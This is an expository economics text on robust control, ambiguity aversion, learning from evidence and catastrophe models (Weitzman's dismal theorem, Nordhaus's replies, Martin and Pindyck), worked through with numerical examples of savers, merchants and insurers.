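The savers so far know the odds of a good or bad year. A saver might instead have a model of her income and suspect that it is wrong. Robust control, a method that economists adapted from engineering, gives her a way to plan. She imagines an opponent who alters the model to hurt her and pays a penalty for every alteration. Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, write the game in a form that, for a saver, becomes

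min over w, max over c of E Σ βᵗ [ u(cₜ) + βθ · w²ₜ₊₁ ]

She chooses her consumption c each year to make the sum as large as possible. The opponent chooses w, a shift in the average of next year's income shock, to make the sum as small as possible. The number θ sets the penalty. A very large θ means that she trusts her model, and she becomes more afraid that it is wrong as θ gets smaller.

The penalty is based on relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When shocks are normally distributed, the relative entropy of a shift in their mean is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. The opponent therefore faces a small penalty for small errors, which are hard to detect in data, and a large penalty for large ones. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) connect several versions of this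 game to one another and to maxmin expected utility.

Suppose a saver's utility each year is minus the square of her shortfall, the amount by which her spending falls below what she wants. She expects a shortfall of $10 next year, and her income has a standard deviation of $1. The opponent picks w to minimize −(10 + w)² + θw², which gives w = 10/(θ − 1). Next year's expected loss counts θ/(θ − 1) times as much as if she trusted her model. If β is 0.96, her effective weight on next year is 0.96 × θ/(θ − 1).

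| Penalty θ | Shift she fears | Shortfall she plans for | Weight on next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear (θ infinite) | $0 | $10 | 0.96 |
| 25 | $0.42 | $10.42 | 1.00 |
| 2 | $10 | $20 | 1.92 |
| 1.1 | $100 | $110 | 10.6 |
| 1.01 | $1,000 | $1,010 | 97 |
| Below 1 | No limit | No limit | None |

At a penalty of 25, she saves exactly as much as someone who trusts the model and does not discount the future at all. Her fear that the model is wrong has the same effect on her saving as greater patience.

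Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini (1999), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, established this equivalence for a saver with quadratic utility who lives forever. QuantEcon's lecture of the same name sets out the theorem. If a saver trusts her model and her βR is 1, then for any degree of fear up to a limit, there is a less patient saver with that fear who consumes and invests exactly as the first saver does. QuantEcon's *A Robust LQ Bewley Model* extends this to an economy of people who have different degrees of fear and different discount factors but all save alike.

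In Hansen and Sargent's numerical example, which uses American post-war data, the discount factor β is 0.9971 per quarter and βR is 1, so a saver who trusts her model has no tendency to raise or lower her consumption over time. If she has some fear that her model is wrong, the gap between her consumption and the level at which she would want nothing more shrinks by an average of 0.24% a quarter. A trusting saver with a β of 0.9995 would behave identically. The fearful saver still spends the same fraction of her wealth, including the present value of her expected income, but she forecasts that income pessimistically. If her original model is right, her income exceeds her forecasts on average and her savings build up.

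This saving occurs even with quadratic utility, where ordinary precautionary saving is zero. But an observer cannot tell from consumption and investment alone whether people are fearful or patient, so Hansen, Sargent and Tallarini used asset prices to separate the two.

### Whether fear can carry a saver past the threshold

Because fear acts like patience, it can push a saver's effective βR above 1. In Hansen and Sargent's example, βR is exactly 1, but fear makes the saver act as if it were 0.9995/0.9971, or about 1.002. The theorem of Hansen and colleagues also covers a saver whose βR is below 1: with the right amount of fear, she saves just as a saver without fear would if βR were 1.

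Crossing the line does not make her hedge without end in that model, because quadratic utility has a level of consumption beyond which she wants no more. Her consumption drifts towards this level, covering about half the distance in 72 years, and eventually hovers around it, so she fails the total test.

A saver with power utility, such as −1/c or the logarithm, always wants to consume more. If she doubts only the forecast of her income, her fear should fade as she grows richer, because losing her salary would hurt her less. The opponent gains less by shifting the forecast and, since the penalty for doing so is unchanged, shifts it less. An impatient saver would then build a larger buffer than Carroll's saver does, but she would still stop adding to it.

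Doubts about the return on savings do not fade in this way, because the possible loss grows with wealth. Suppose a woman lives entirely off her wealth and has a β of 0.96. The return is 3% every year, but she thinks it might be as low as zero and plans for that. The table shows how $100 of her wealth changes over a century. The number γ measures how quickly marginal utility falls as consumption rises; it is 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for a utility of −1/c.

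| γ | Share spent each year if she trusts 3% | Share spent if she plans for 0% | Wealth after a century, trusting | Wealth after a century, planning for 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1% | 7.8% | $11 | $0.55 |
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% | $32 | $32 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 2.0% | $57 | $250 |
| 4 | 3.2% | 1.0% | $75 | $693 |

When γ is 2 or 4, ambiguity aversion turns a saver who would slowly run down her wealth into one whose wealth grows forever. She also passes the share test. When γ is 2, she saves an extra 1.4% of her wealth each year, however rich she is. But when γ is 0.5, ambiguity aversion makes her spend faster, because saving looks less worthwhile. Ambiguity aversion therefore has no fixed effect on this kind of saving, much as it has none on self-protection.

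The growing fortunes also depend on a worst case that never changes. Even after her savings have earned 3% for a hundred years, the woman in the table still plans for a return of zero.

### When the penalty is too weak

In the last row of the earlier table, the opponent's gain from a shift grows faster than the penalty. If θ is 0.9 and the saver expects no shortfall, a shift of w is worth −w² + 0.9w² = −0.1w² to her. A larger shift is always worse, so there is no worst case. Control theorists call the value of θ at which this starts the breakdown point, which here is 1.

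When fear passes the breakdown point, every plan has a value of minus infinity, whether she saves everything or nothing. The rule cannot rank the plans, so the problem has no solution. Fear this strong therefore does not produce an unlimited demand for safety, and none of the three tests applies, because there is no amount of protection to test.

Her saving also does not grow without limit as θ approaches 1 from above, because she gains nothing by saving more than it takes to eliminate next year's shortfall. Suppose she expects to be $20 short over two years and can divide the shortfall between them. She leaves $10.20 of it for next year if she trusts her model, and 20 cents if θ is 1.01.

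The breakdown point depends on the setting. If her income had a standard deviation of $3, it would be 9, because a given entropy would then allow a shift three times as large. It is also higher over a long life than over two years, because she fears a new shift every year and each adds to the harm from the others. In the permanent-income model, as QuantEcon explains, the formula for her behaviour contains a square root, and beyond a certain degree of fear the number under it is negative. In practice modellers choose a penalty well above the breakdown point, for instance by considering how easily data could distinguish the feared model from the trusted one, as in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering* (Hansen, Sargent and Wang, 2002).

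Breakdown requires a utility function with no floor, such as the quadratic one here. If utility has a floor, no shift can push hers below it, and the penalty only adds to the total. Every plan then has a finite worst case, however weak the penalty is. If the penalty is very weak, though, most plans may look almost equally bad. A ceiling on utility would not prevent breakdown, because the quadratic function already has one, reached when the shortfall is zero.

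## Theory: whether evidence and calibrated beliefs end worst-case reasoning

A worst-case planner can drop a prior from her set once the evidence makes it implausible, and as her worst case improves, she should want less protection. A saver who has earned 3% a year for a hundred years, for example, doesn't have to keep planning for a return of zero.

### How fast a clean record improves the worst case

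Suppose a disaster has the same unknown probability p every year, and none has occurred in n years. For a given p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the planner keeps only the values of p that make this chance at least 5%, the highest she keeps is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. This upper limit is about 10% after 30 years and 1% after 300, and it never reaches zero.

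She may stop buying protection long before then. The merchant with separate stores, each holding goods worth 100 coins, spent 9% of his fortune on guards when thieves were certain to empty an unguarded store. Now let p be the chance of theft without guards. Spending x coins on guards still divides that chance by 1 + x. Suppose his only evidence is one unguarded store nearby that nobody has robbed for n years. His cheapest policy is to spend √(100p) − 1 coins per store, or nothing if that is negative.

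The table compares two ways of choosing p. The worst-case merchant takes the highest value that the 5% cut-off does not rule out. The other merchant has a single prior that treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which puts the chance of a theft next year at 1/(n + 2).

| Years without a theft | Worst-case chance | Guards per store, worst case | Single-prior chance | Guards per store, single prior |
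|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 4.1 coins | 8.3% | 1.9 coins |
| 30 | 9.5% | 2.1 coins | 3.1% | 0.8 coins |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.7 coins | 1.0% | 0 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0 | 0.3% | 0 |

Both merchants eventually dismiss the guards at every store, however many they own, but the worst-case merchant takes about three times as long. The woman who could lose $50 of her $100 in a fire would also stop buying cover. If she used the same cut-off and cover cost 5 cents per dollar, she would buy full cover for the first 58 years without a fire, then less and less, and none after about 115. A stricter cut-off only delays the end of protection. If the merchant kept every value of p that gave his record a chance of at least 0.1%, he would need almost 700 quiet years instead of 300.

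He also learns faster when he can observe more separate cases. If he could watch a thousand unguarded stores that thieves rob independently, he would collect 300 store-years of evidence in under four months. A disaster that would strike every store at once gives him only one observation a year. Protection makes the evidence less informative. If his own stores have always had guards, he can conclude from 30 quiet years that the yearly chance of theft from a guarded store is at most 9.5%. If guards cut the risk to a third, the chance without them could still be 28%.

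This assumes the danger stays the same. If the merchant thinks evidence more than 30 years old is irrelevant to today's thieves, his worst case stays near 10% and he spends about 2% of his fortune on guards forever.

### When different priors come to agree

A planner can also keep every prior, rather than discard some as the merchant did, and update each one by Bayes' rule. Massimo Marinacci showed in 2002 that this removes ambiguity for someone who draws repeatedly from one urn with replacement, provided that every prior gives the true mix some probability. Marinacci and Massari (2019), in *Learning from ambiguous and misspecified models*, extended the result to people whose models do not include the true one, as long as the data eventually favour one of their models over the rest.

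In one of Marinacci and Massari's examples, a man believes that an urn is either one-third or two-thirds white. One of his priors gives the two possibilities equal odds, and another gives the whiter urn a probability of 3/4. His chance of drawing white is therefore 50% or 58%. If seven of his first ten draws are white, these become 64.7% and 66.0%. But if the colours alternate, the two possibilities are tied after every second draw because they fit the data equally well, so his figures keep returning to 50% and 58%, however many draws he makes. Marinacci and Massari expect such ties to be rare in simple settings but are cautious about real ones. No statistical test has yet identified the best model of stock returns, despite all the available data.

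They also describe models that assign the same probability to the outcome that keeps occurring but different probabilities to the others. Suppose two models both give a quiet year a probability of one half, but one makes fire three times as likely as flood and the other makes flood three times as likely as fire. No number of quiet years can show which model is right, so a household that has seen nothing else does not learn which danger to prepare for.

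Both failures depend on a short list of models. Massari and Newton (2020) proved in *When does ambiguity fade away?* that if every prior is spread smoothly over all possible values of the unknown quantity, ambiguity fades even when the frequencies in the data never settle down. Their theorem covers a coin whose share of heads stays away from 0 and 1, not directly a hazard that has never struck. For that case, a common type of prior puts the chance of disaster next year, after *n* quiet years, at *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*), as if the planner had started with a record of *a* disasters and *b* quiet years. If *b* is 1 and *a* can be anything from 0.1 to 1, the planner's estimates range from 9% to 50% at the start, 0.3% to 3.1% after 30 years and 0.03% to 0.33% after 300. The gap in percentage points shrinks toward zero, but the highest estimate stays about ten times the lowest. That ratio hardly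 matters for a loss of $50, but it matters a great deal for a loss so large that even a 0.03% chance is worth paying to avoid.

### When part of the world keeps changing

*Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) studies someone who believes that she can learn some features of her environment but not others. In one example, an urn holds five balls. A coin toss decides whether one ball is black or white, and the other four include at least one of each color. In one version, the urn never changes. In another, the ball chosen by the coin toss stays the same, but every period a new administrator, who knows nothing about the earlier urns, replaces the other four.

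Before the first draw, the two versions look identical, and if she takes every mix seriously, she puts the chance of black between 30% and 70%. Now suppose that 60% of a very long series of draws are black. With the fixed urn, she puts the chance of black at 60%. With changing urns, she concludes only that the coin ball is black. The next urn could hold two to four black balls, so her range is 40% to 80%, which is higher than before but just as wide. Epstein and Schneider call this condition time-invariant ambiguity.

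Their learner considers many theories, each made up of a prior and a guess about every past urn. She discards a theory if it makes the data less than α times as likely as the best theory does, where she chooses α. For a fixed hazard that has never struck, setting α to 5% gives the rule of three. A small sample can leave her with a wider range of probabilities for the next draw than she started with. If α is 10% and three of the first five draws are black, she puts the chance that the coin ball is black at between 40% and 80%, and the chance that the next draw is black at between 28% and 76%.

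In the merchant's case, suppose the chance of theft has a fixed part and a part that can change from year to year by up to two percentage points, for reasons he does not understand. A long record without thefts brings his estimate of the fixed part towards zero, but next year's worst case stays at 2%. He then spends about 0.4 coins on each store forever, which passes the share test at 0.4% of his fortune. All of this spending depends on the two-point range. In Epstein and Schneider's model, as in ordinary Bayesian models, the modeller assumes at the outset what a person can and cannot learn.

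Even a constant quantity can take centuries to estimate precisely if the data are noisy. Epstein and Schneider's investor learns about the average return on American stocks, whose yearly standard deviation is about 19%. With α at 5%, a century of data narrows the average to within about 4.7 percentage points on either side of the estimate. If the saver's investments had been this volatile, with an average return of 3%, she would have needed about 240 years of data to rule out a true average of zero, so her pessimism after one century looks less stubborn.

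Ambiguity can persist even with a single unchanging urn, depending on how people learn. *Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* describes a learner who updates only the priors that pass a plausibility test. The model was inspired by *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle*, an experiment in which violations of expected utility did not decrease as people gathered data. In the smooth model, by contrast, ambiguity shrinks with learning when the hidden quantity is constant. In *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity*, Archankul and Thijssen (2025) study a manager who learns about an unknown trend in a cash reserve. The variance of the manager's belief falls towards zero, although ambiguity still leads the manager to step in earlier.

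### When any news makes things worse

Some evidence widens the range of possible probabilities whatever it turns out to be. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman analysed this effect, called "dilation", in 1993. Suppose the merchant knows that the chance of a theft tonight is exactly 10%. His neighbour's dog barks on half of all nights, but the merchant doesn't know whether it barks at thieves or goes quiet because they feed it. If he hears a bark, the chance of theft could be anywhere from zero, if thieves come only on silent nights, to 20%, if they come only on barking ones. If he hears nothing, the range is the same, so his exact 10% widens to 0 to 20% whether or not the dog barks.

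Suppose he values money in proportion to its amount and could lose 100 coins. Before listening, he would pay up to 10 coins for full cover. After listening, he would pay up to 20, whether or not the dog barks. If cover costs 15 coins, he refuses it in the evening but can predict that he will buy it at midnight. By his evening valuation, that purchase would leave him 5 coins worse off, so he would pay up to 5 coins to have the dog kept out of earshot.

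Dilation happens only when he knows very little about how the signal relates to the danger. If he could compare the barking with the thefts over many nights, he would learn the connection, and the bark would become useful. He can't do this with a signal about something that happens only once.

### Fearing only what the data cannot rule out

Robust control also ties fear to evidence, through a penalty θ that limits how far the worst case can depart from the trusted model. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2002), in *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion*, restrict the feared models to those that are hard to tell apart from the trusted model in a finite sample. The usual measure is the detection error probability. The modeller simulates data from the trusted model and from the worst case, uses a likelihood-ratio test to guess which model produced each sample, and counts how often the guess is wrong.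 An error rate of 50% means the data are useless for telling the models apart, and a rate near zero means the agent could easily have noticed the difference. Modellers often choose θ so that the rate is around 5% or 10%.

The woman in the previous section's saving example expected a $10 shortfall, her income had a standard deviation of $1, and her discount factor was 0.96. If she fears that her average income is w dollars lower than she thinks, the error rate after n years of data is Φ(−w√n/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Holding the rate at 10% gives w = 2.56/√n.

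| Years of data | Shift she fears | Penalty θ | Weight on next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $0.51 | 20.5 | 1.01 |
| 100 | $0.26 | 40 | 0.98 |
| 400 | $0.13 | 79 | 0.97 |
| 10,000 | $0.03 | 391 | 0.96 |

With less than about 38 years of data, her fear makes her act as if next year mattered more than this one. With more data, the weight she puts on next year drops below 1 and slowly returns to 0.96, the weight of someone who trusts the model. But this happens only if she raises θ as the data accumulate, and modellers usually set it once for the sample they have. In the recursive version of the theory, Hansen and colleagues also have the opponent distort only events that have not happened yet, so a long record does not use up his budget.

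The yardstick allows much more fear of rare disasters than of ordinary shocks. In *Doubts and Variability*, Bidder and Smith (2018) modelled an agent who believes that economic disasters strike 2.5 times a century on average. Her worst case had about seven or nine a century, depending on which market price of risk they matched. Even with 250 quarters of data, about 62 years, tests to distinguish her worst case from her original belief had error rates of 19% and 12%, respectively. Rare disasters suit the opponent because they do great harm but seldom appear in a sample. Even the best possible test of whether a disaster has a yearly chance of 0.1% or 1% is wrong 30% of the time after 60 years and about 12% of the time after 300.

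### An agent with one calibrated prior

If an agent has a single, calibrated prior, about a tenth of the events she considers 10% likely will happen. Like anyone with a single prior, she pays nothing extra to avoid ambiguity, but she still hedges known risks, as did the merchant who knew his odds exactly.

Calibration doesn't determine how much protection a homeowner should buy. Suppose one house in nine has old wiring and a 10% chance of fire, while the others have a 1% chance. A forecaster who gives every house 2% is calibrated, and so is one who gives 10% to the houses with old wiring and 1% to the rest. If insurance costs 5 cents per dollar of cover, an owner with old wiring buys none if she relies on the first forecaster but insures the whole loss if she relies on the second.

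Calibration is also hard to check where it matters most. A weather forecaster who has said "30%" a thousand times should see rain on about 300 of those days, and a miss of more than about 30 days would be suspicious. A forecaster who gives each of a hundred independent dangers a yearly chance of 0.1% expects three disasters in 30 years. If the true chances were twice as high, she would still see three or fewer about 15% of the time. A good record on rain is little evidence of skill with pandemics, because rain gives forecasters constant feedback that pandemics don't. As Hansen and Sargent put it, data are often not rich along the dimensions that matter for decisions.

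### Hazards that nobody has listed

Every agent so far has had a complete list of what could go wrong. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø described how a person's beliefs might change when her list grows. She keeps the relative likelihoods of the outcomes she already knew about. If she gave fire a 1% chance and flood a 2% chance, and then hears about sinkholes, she may lower both figures, but she still considers flood twice as likely as fire. The rule doesn't determine what probability she gives sinkholes.

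In 2017 Karni and Vierø modelled a person who expects to discover things she cannot yet describe. She assigns a probability to making such a discovery and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. She dreads the unknown if that utility is low and looks forward to it if it is high. Simon Grant and John Quiggin argued that someone who has often been surprised has reason to expect more discoveries, because she can infer that her current list of possibilities is probably incomplete too.

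She can also estimate how often to expect surprises. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method for this, which he credited to Alan Turing. Suppose an insurer has recorded 200 losses, and 12 of them were each the only one of their kind. The chance that the next loss will be of a new kind is roughly 12 in 200, or 6%. If surprises become rarer, the estimate falls, much as the rule of three's bound does for a single named danger.

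The estimate covers only how often surprises come. The next one could be a cracked pipe or a war, so the cap on insurance demand does not apply, because it depends on knowing the largest possible loss. Savings help even with losses that nobody foresaw, so a person who worries about unlisted dangers has a reason to keep a general reserve. Years without losses from the dangers on her list give her little reason to reduce it.

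### Whether an ideal reasoner would be averse to ambiguity

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity aversion is a mistake. They suggested that distrusting unknown odds is a useful habit in ordinary life, where people who offer bets may have rigged them, and that people carry this habit into experiments where nobody has rigged anything. They also objected that theories of ambiguity aversion imply that a rational agent would refuse free information, as the merchant does when he pays to avoid hearing the dog, or let sunk costs affect her choices.

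Marciano Siniscalchi replied that such behaviour reflects a trade-off that comes naturally with ambiguity. The merchant can foresee that hearing the bark will make him abandon the plan he now prefers, and paying to avoid it is one way of keeping to that plan. Epstein and Schneider's learner never reverses her plans. But to be consistent in their sense, the merchant would have to treat the chance of theft as anything from 0 to 20% before he listens, although he knows that it is 10%. He would then pay up to 20 coins for cover all evening.

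Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler defended ambiguity aversion on different grounds, also in 2009. Savage's axioms require a person's beliefs to be consistent, but do not require her to have reasons for them. When she has no information that favours one prior over another, picking one is arbitrary, and the three think it can be more rational to admit that she does not know than to act as if she did.

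How much the dispute matters depends on the evidence. After 300 quiet years, the merchant with a single prior and the merchant who plans for the worst both do without guards. But two people who each hold a single prior, one with "a" at 0.1 and the other at 1, still disagree tenfold about how likely a danger is if it has never struck. Both are coherent, and the record of that danger alone cannot yet show which of them is right. If the possible loss is large enough, the second might spend heavily on protection that the first thinks worthless, though neither is averse to ambiguity. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's objections count against the worst-case rule but do not help these two people choose a prior. Hansen and Sargent suggest calling such choices "prudent" instead of "rational", since there are several competing sets of axioms for rationality. They also warn that a planner who considers only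 bad outcomes can choose extreme policies that work poorly in normal times.

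## Catastrophe models: when willingness to pay has no limit

A planner with a single prior may pay almost anything to avoid a possible loss that is bad enough, even if she has no aversion to ambiguity. Martin Weitzman thought climate change might be such a loss, and in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) he proved what he called the "dismal theorem". Under this theorem, if a society has limited data about its future consumption, and its marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, then the expected value of a small, sure addition to its future consumption is infinite.

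### Deriving the theorem

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Society consumes 1 unit now and C units in the future, after subtracting all damage from climate change. Its utility is C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures how quickly marginal utility falls, as it did for the saver who doubted her returns. In exchange for a little more sure consumption in the future, society would give up present consumption at the rate

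M = β · E[C^(−γ)] = β · E[e^(−γY)]

Here β is the weight on future utility and Y is the logarithm of C, so Y measures growth between the two periods. If Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and a known standard deviation s, this becomes

M = β · e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2)

This price is finite. If β is 1, γ is 2, μ is 1 (so that consumption typically grows to about 2.7 times its present level) and s is 0.5, then M is 0.22.

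Now suppose society does not know s and has to infer it from n past observations. Weitzman starts with a prior density proportional to a power of 1/s, because such a prior does not depend on the units of measurement. With a prior of 1/s, Bayes' rule gives a density that falls roughly like 1/sⁿ⁺¹ when s is large. The price for a given s rises much faster than this density falls, like e^(2s²) when γ is 2. The table shows the results for ten observations with a standard deviation of 0.5.

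| Possible value of s | Price M if s has this value | Plausibility compared with s = 0.5 | Price × plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 403 | 0.00003 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 11 trillion | 0.00000002 | 170,000 |
| 8 | 5 × 10⁵⁴ | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁴³ |

The overall price is an average over every possible s, weighted by plausibility. The average is infinite because the last column eventually grows without limit. With 1,000 observations, the column would fall until s reached about 16, but would then also grow without limit.

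Averaging over s turns the normal distribution of Y into a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails. Weitzman calls a tail fat if its probabilities approach zero more slowly than exponentially.

### Which assumptions make the price infinite

The theorem uses ordinary expected utility and a single prior. Weitzman remarks that explaining why people fear unknown probabilities so much may therefore not require a separate postulate of ambiguity aversion. But the society in his model does not dislike ignorance as such. Its willingness to pay would also be infinite if it knew for certain that growth followed a Student-t distribution.

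Willingness to pay becomes infinite because of futures in which consumption falls almost to zero. In the row where s is 4, most of the price comes from futures in which consumption is about 0.00000000000003 of today's level. Nobody could live on that, but the utility function −1/C still assigns an enormous loss to a further tenfold drop.

Weitzman shows that the price is also infinite for any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above zero as consumption falls. This includes the square root of C, which has a floor of zero, so a floor on utility does not make the price finite, though it does limit the total that society would pay. With square-root utility, if today's consumption gives a utility of 1, a guarantee of 1% of that consumption can add at most 0.1 to future utility. The price per unit is infinite only as the guarantee approaches zero. With −1/C, by contrast, the expected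 utility of the future is minus infinity, so even a tiny guarantee is an infinite improvement.

A prior that falls faster than any power of 1/s as s grows can also make the price finite. Weitzman accepts this but says that the price then depends on how quickly the prior falls, which the data cannot determine. The price can also be finite if his planner knows that the loss is limited, as when it affects only a small part of her wealth.

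### Putting a value on survival

To get a finite answer, Weitzman sets a minimum level of consumption, D, at which society dies, and gives death a utility of zero. He chooses D by analogy with the "value of a statistical life", an estimate based on how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If λ is that value as a multiple of yearly consumption, and γ is 2, then D = 1/(1 + λ). Weitzman takes λ to be about 100 for individuals, which puts D at about 1% of today's consumption. He thinks λ should be much larger for civilization as a whole, and tries 1,000.

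The table applies this floor to the example above, in which the observed standard deviation is 0.5.

| What society knows about s | Price M if λ = 100 | If λ = 1,000 | If λ = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| s is exactly 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Ten observations | 0.28 | 0.31 | about 35 |
| Three observations | about 11 | about 350 | about 47 million |

For any given λ, enough data will bring the price close to its value when s is known, but for any given amount of data, a large enough λ will make the price as high as one likes. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how scarce the evidence is compared with how much is at stake. With ten observations and a λ of 1,000, the unknown tail hardly matters.

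Weitzman uses this comparison to rank dangers. Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past collisions, so he regards the risk from asteroids as small and fairly well known. He thinks a disaster from genetically modified crops is implausible because countless mutations have already been tested by natural selection. He considers climate change much more worrying than either because the rapid release of so much greenhouse gas has no close precedent.

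Being willing to pay any price for a small guarantee does not mean paying an infinite sum, because a society cannot give up more than all of its consumption. If catastrophe has a known probability p, and society can remove it entirely, the largest share of consumption it would give up is pλ/(1 + pλ). In Weitzman's example, p is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, so society would pay up to 83% of its consumption. If λ were 100, it would pay up to 33%. The share approaches 100% as λ grows. It also rises with wealth, because this utility function has a ceiling as well as a floor. If the society with λ = 100 were ten times richer, with the same D, it would pay up to 83% instead of 33%. Willingness to pay can therefore pass the share test with a known probability, a single prior and bounded utility. How much the society spends still depends on what the protection costs.

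### Nordhaus's replies

William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem's conditions are limited and do not cover a wide range of uncertain situations. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected to the way it treats consumption near zero. If utility has no floor, the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 10⁻²⁰, or 10 to the power of minus a million. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic and suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad, as health economists do with an individual's death. Weitzman's λ also sets a finite value, so on this point the two disagree mostly about how large that value could be.

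They also disagree about how fat the tail is. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the probability density of consumption c near zero is proportional to cᵏ, so expected marginal utility is finite if γ is less than k + 1. With γ at 2.5 and k at 1.5, γ is exactly at that limit, and he describes expected utility as bounded. With γ at 3.5 and k at 1, both expected utility and expected marginal utility are infinite. A fat tail therefore makes expected marginal utility infinite only if the tail is very fat or risk aversion is very high.

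To estimate k, Nordhaus collected changes in output per person for 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by at least 15% in about 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than 50% in about 1%. His estimates of k were about 4.2 for all these declines and 2.4 for those above 70%. If k is 3, expected marginal utility is infinite only if γ is at least 4, which he considers higher than people's usual risk aversion.

 

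These estimates do not test Weitzman's assumption, because he assumes a fat tail in the logarithm of consumption, not in consumption itself as Nordhaus does. With a k of 3, a fall to 0.1% of today's consumption is 10,000 times less likely than a fall to 1%. In the example with ten observations, it is only about 26 times less likely. National declines of 15% to 90% are also weak evidence about a worldwide fall to 1% of today's consumption, which has never happened.

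Weitzman averaged 22 studies of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. He put the chance of more than 7°C at about 5% and of more than 10°C at about 1%. After allowing for gases that warming might release from permafrost and elsewhere, he raised these thresholds to 11.5°C and 22.6°C. He then rounded them down to 10°C and 20°C and called the resulting estimates extremely crude. Nordhaus objected that one cannot average the upper limits of several studies. If one sample has ten observations and another has ten thousand, the average of their limits is far too wide, because the larger sample should almost entirely determine the result. He also used a 400,000-year record from Antarctic ice to argue that the warming from a doubling cannot exceed about 12°C. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change narrowed its likely range for this warming to between 2.5°C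 and 4°C, from the 2°C to 4.5°C that Weitzman had used.

Weitzman had anticipated the argument from an upper limit. He wrote that even if physics ruled out warming above some level, nobody knows how much harm very high temperatures would do, so the possible loss of welfare would still have no useful limit. He later wrote, in a symposium with Nordhaus, that he was far more committed to his basic ideas about fat tails than to the technicalities (Weitzman 2011).

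Nordhaus's most important objection for endless hedging is that the theorem contains no policies. It describes how bad the future looks, but the value of a policy depends on how much it would change that future. If no available technology could stop the largest asteroids, a defence programme would not change the damage they cause, so that damage would not affect how much to spend on the programme. Weitzman acknowledges that he does not know how much more caution his theorem justifies. He also asks how to compare the fat tail of climate change with the tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. If expected utility is minus infinity whichever remedy society chooses, the calculation cannot rank the remedies, just as robust control cannot rank plans once fear passes its breakdown point.

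### Several catastrophes at once

Even when willingness to pay is finite, a society that faces many dangers cannot decide about each one separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with two catastrophes that are certain to happen unless averted. Society would consume 1 unit now and 1 unit later, but each catastrophe would halve its later consumption. It can avert either one by giving up a fraction of its consumption in both periods. Utility from consumption C is −1/C, and later utility is not discounted.

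If society averts neither, its welfare is −1 − 4 = −5. If it could avert one for free, its welfare would be −3, so it would pay up to 40% of its consumption to avert it. It would pay up to 60% to avert both, rather than 80%. Suppose averting each costs 35%.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
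| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Each catastrophe is worth averting on its own, since society would pay up to 40% to avert it and doing so costs 35%, but the best choice is to avert only one. Paying to avert the first leaves society poorer, so the second payment hurts more. The catastrophe that remains also raises the most society would pay to avert the other, from 33% if there were only one catastrophe to 40%, because losing half of consumption hurts more when people will have less to begin with.

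In their full model, catastrophes strike at random, with known average frequencies, and can recur. They define the benefit of averting a catastrophe as B = (1 − w)^(1−γ) − 1, where w is the largest share of consumption that society would pay to avert it. They define the cost K in the same way, using the share that society actually has to pay. Benefits add up across catastrophes and costs multiply, so society should choose the set that maximizes

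(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

One of their examples has three catastrophes. Averting the first costs a third of consumption and is worth half of consumption, while averting each of the other two costs a fifth and is worth three eighths. The formula gives 1.33 for averting the first alone, 1.37 for averting all three, and 1.41 for averting only the second and third. A society would therefore make a mistake by starting with the first, even though it would choose that one if it could avert only one.

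In another example, society faces a long list of small, independent catastrophes. It would pay 2% of its consumption to avert each one, and averting each one costs 1.5%. With γ at 2, society should avert 17 of them and then stop, however many remain, giving up about 23% of its consumption in total. It should stop after nine if γ is 3, and after six if γ is 4. Costs and losses in the model are shares of consumption, so a richer society would go on paying the same share. The example therefore passes the share test, for the same reason as the merchant's separate stores.

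Greater risk aversion makes society avert fewer catastrophes here because giving up consumption then lowers welfare more. Martin and Pindyck prove that, if risk aversion is high enough and at least one catastrophe is worth averting on its own, society should avert exactly one. With logarithmic utility, it should avert every catastrophe whose benefit exceeds its cost, and averting a hundred of the small ones would take 78% of its consumption. Logarithmic utility means a γ of 1, which is below the range of 2 to 5 that Martin and Pindyck describe as usual in finance and macroeconomics. Some values in that range are also high enough to make the price infinite under Nordhaus's simplified tail.

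Their formula also covers partial protection. Society would pay more than half as much to halve the frequency of a catastrophe as to eliminate it. Under a simple cost function, society should fully avert some dangers, ignore others and partially avert at most one. Martin and Pindyck's companion paper, *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, adds deaths to the model.

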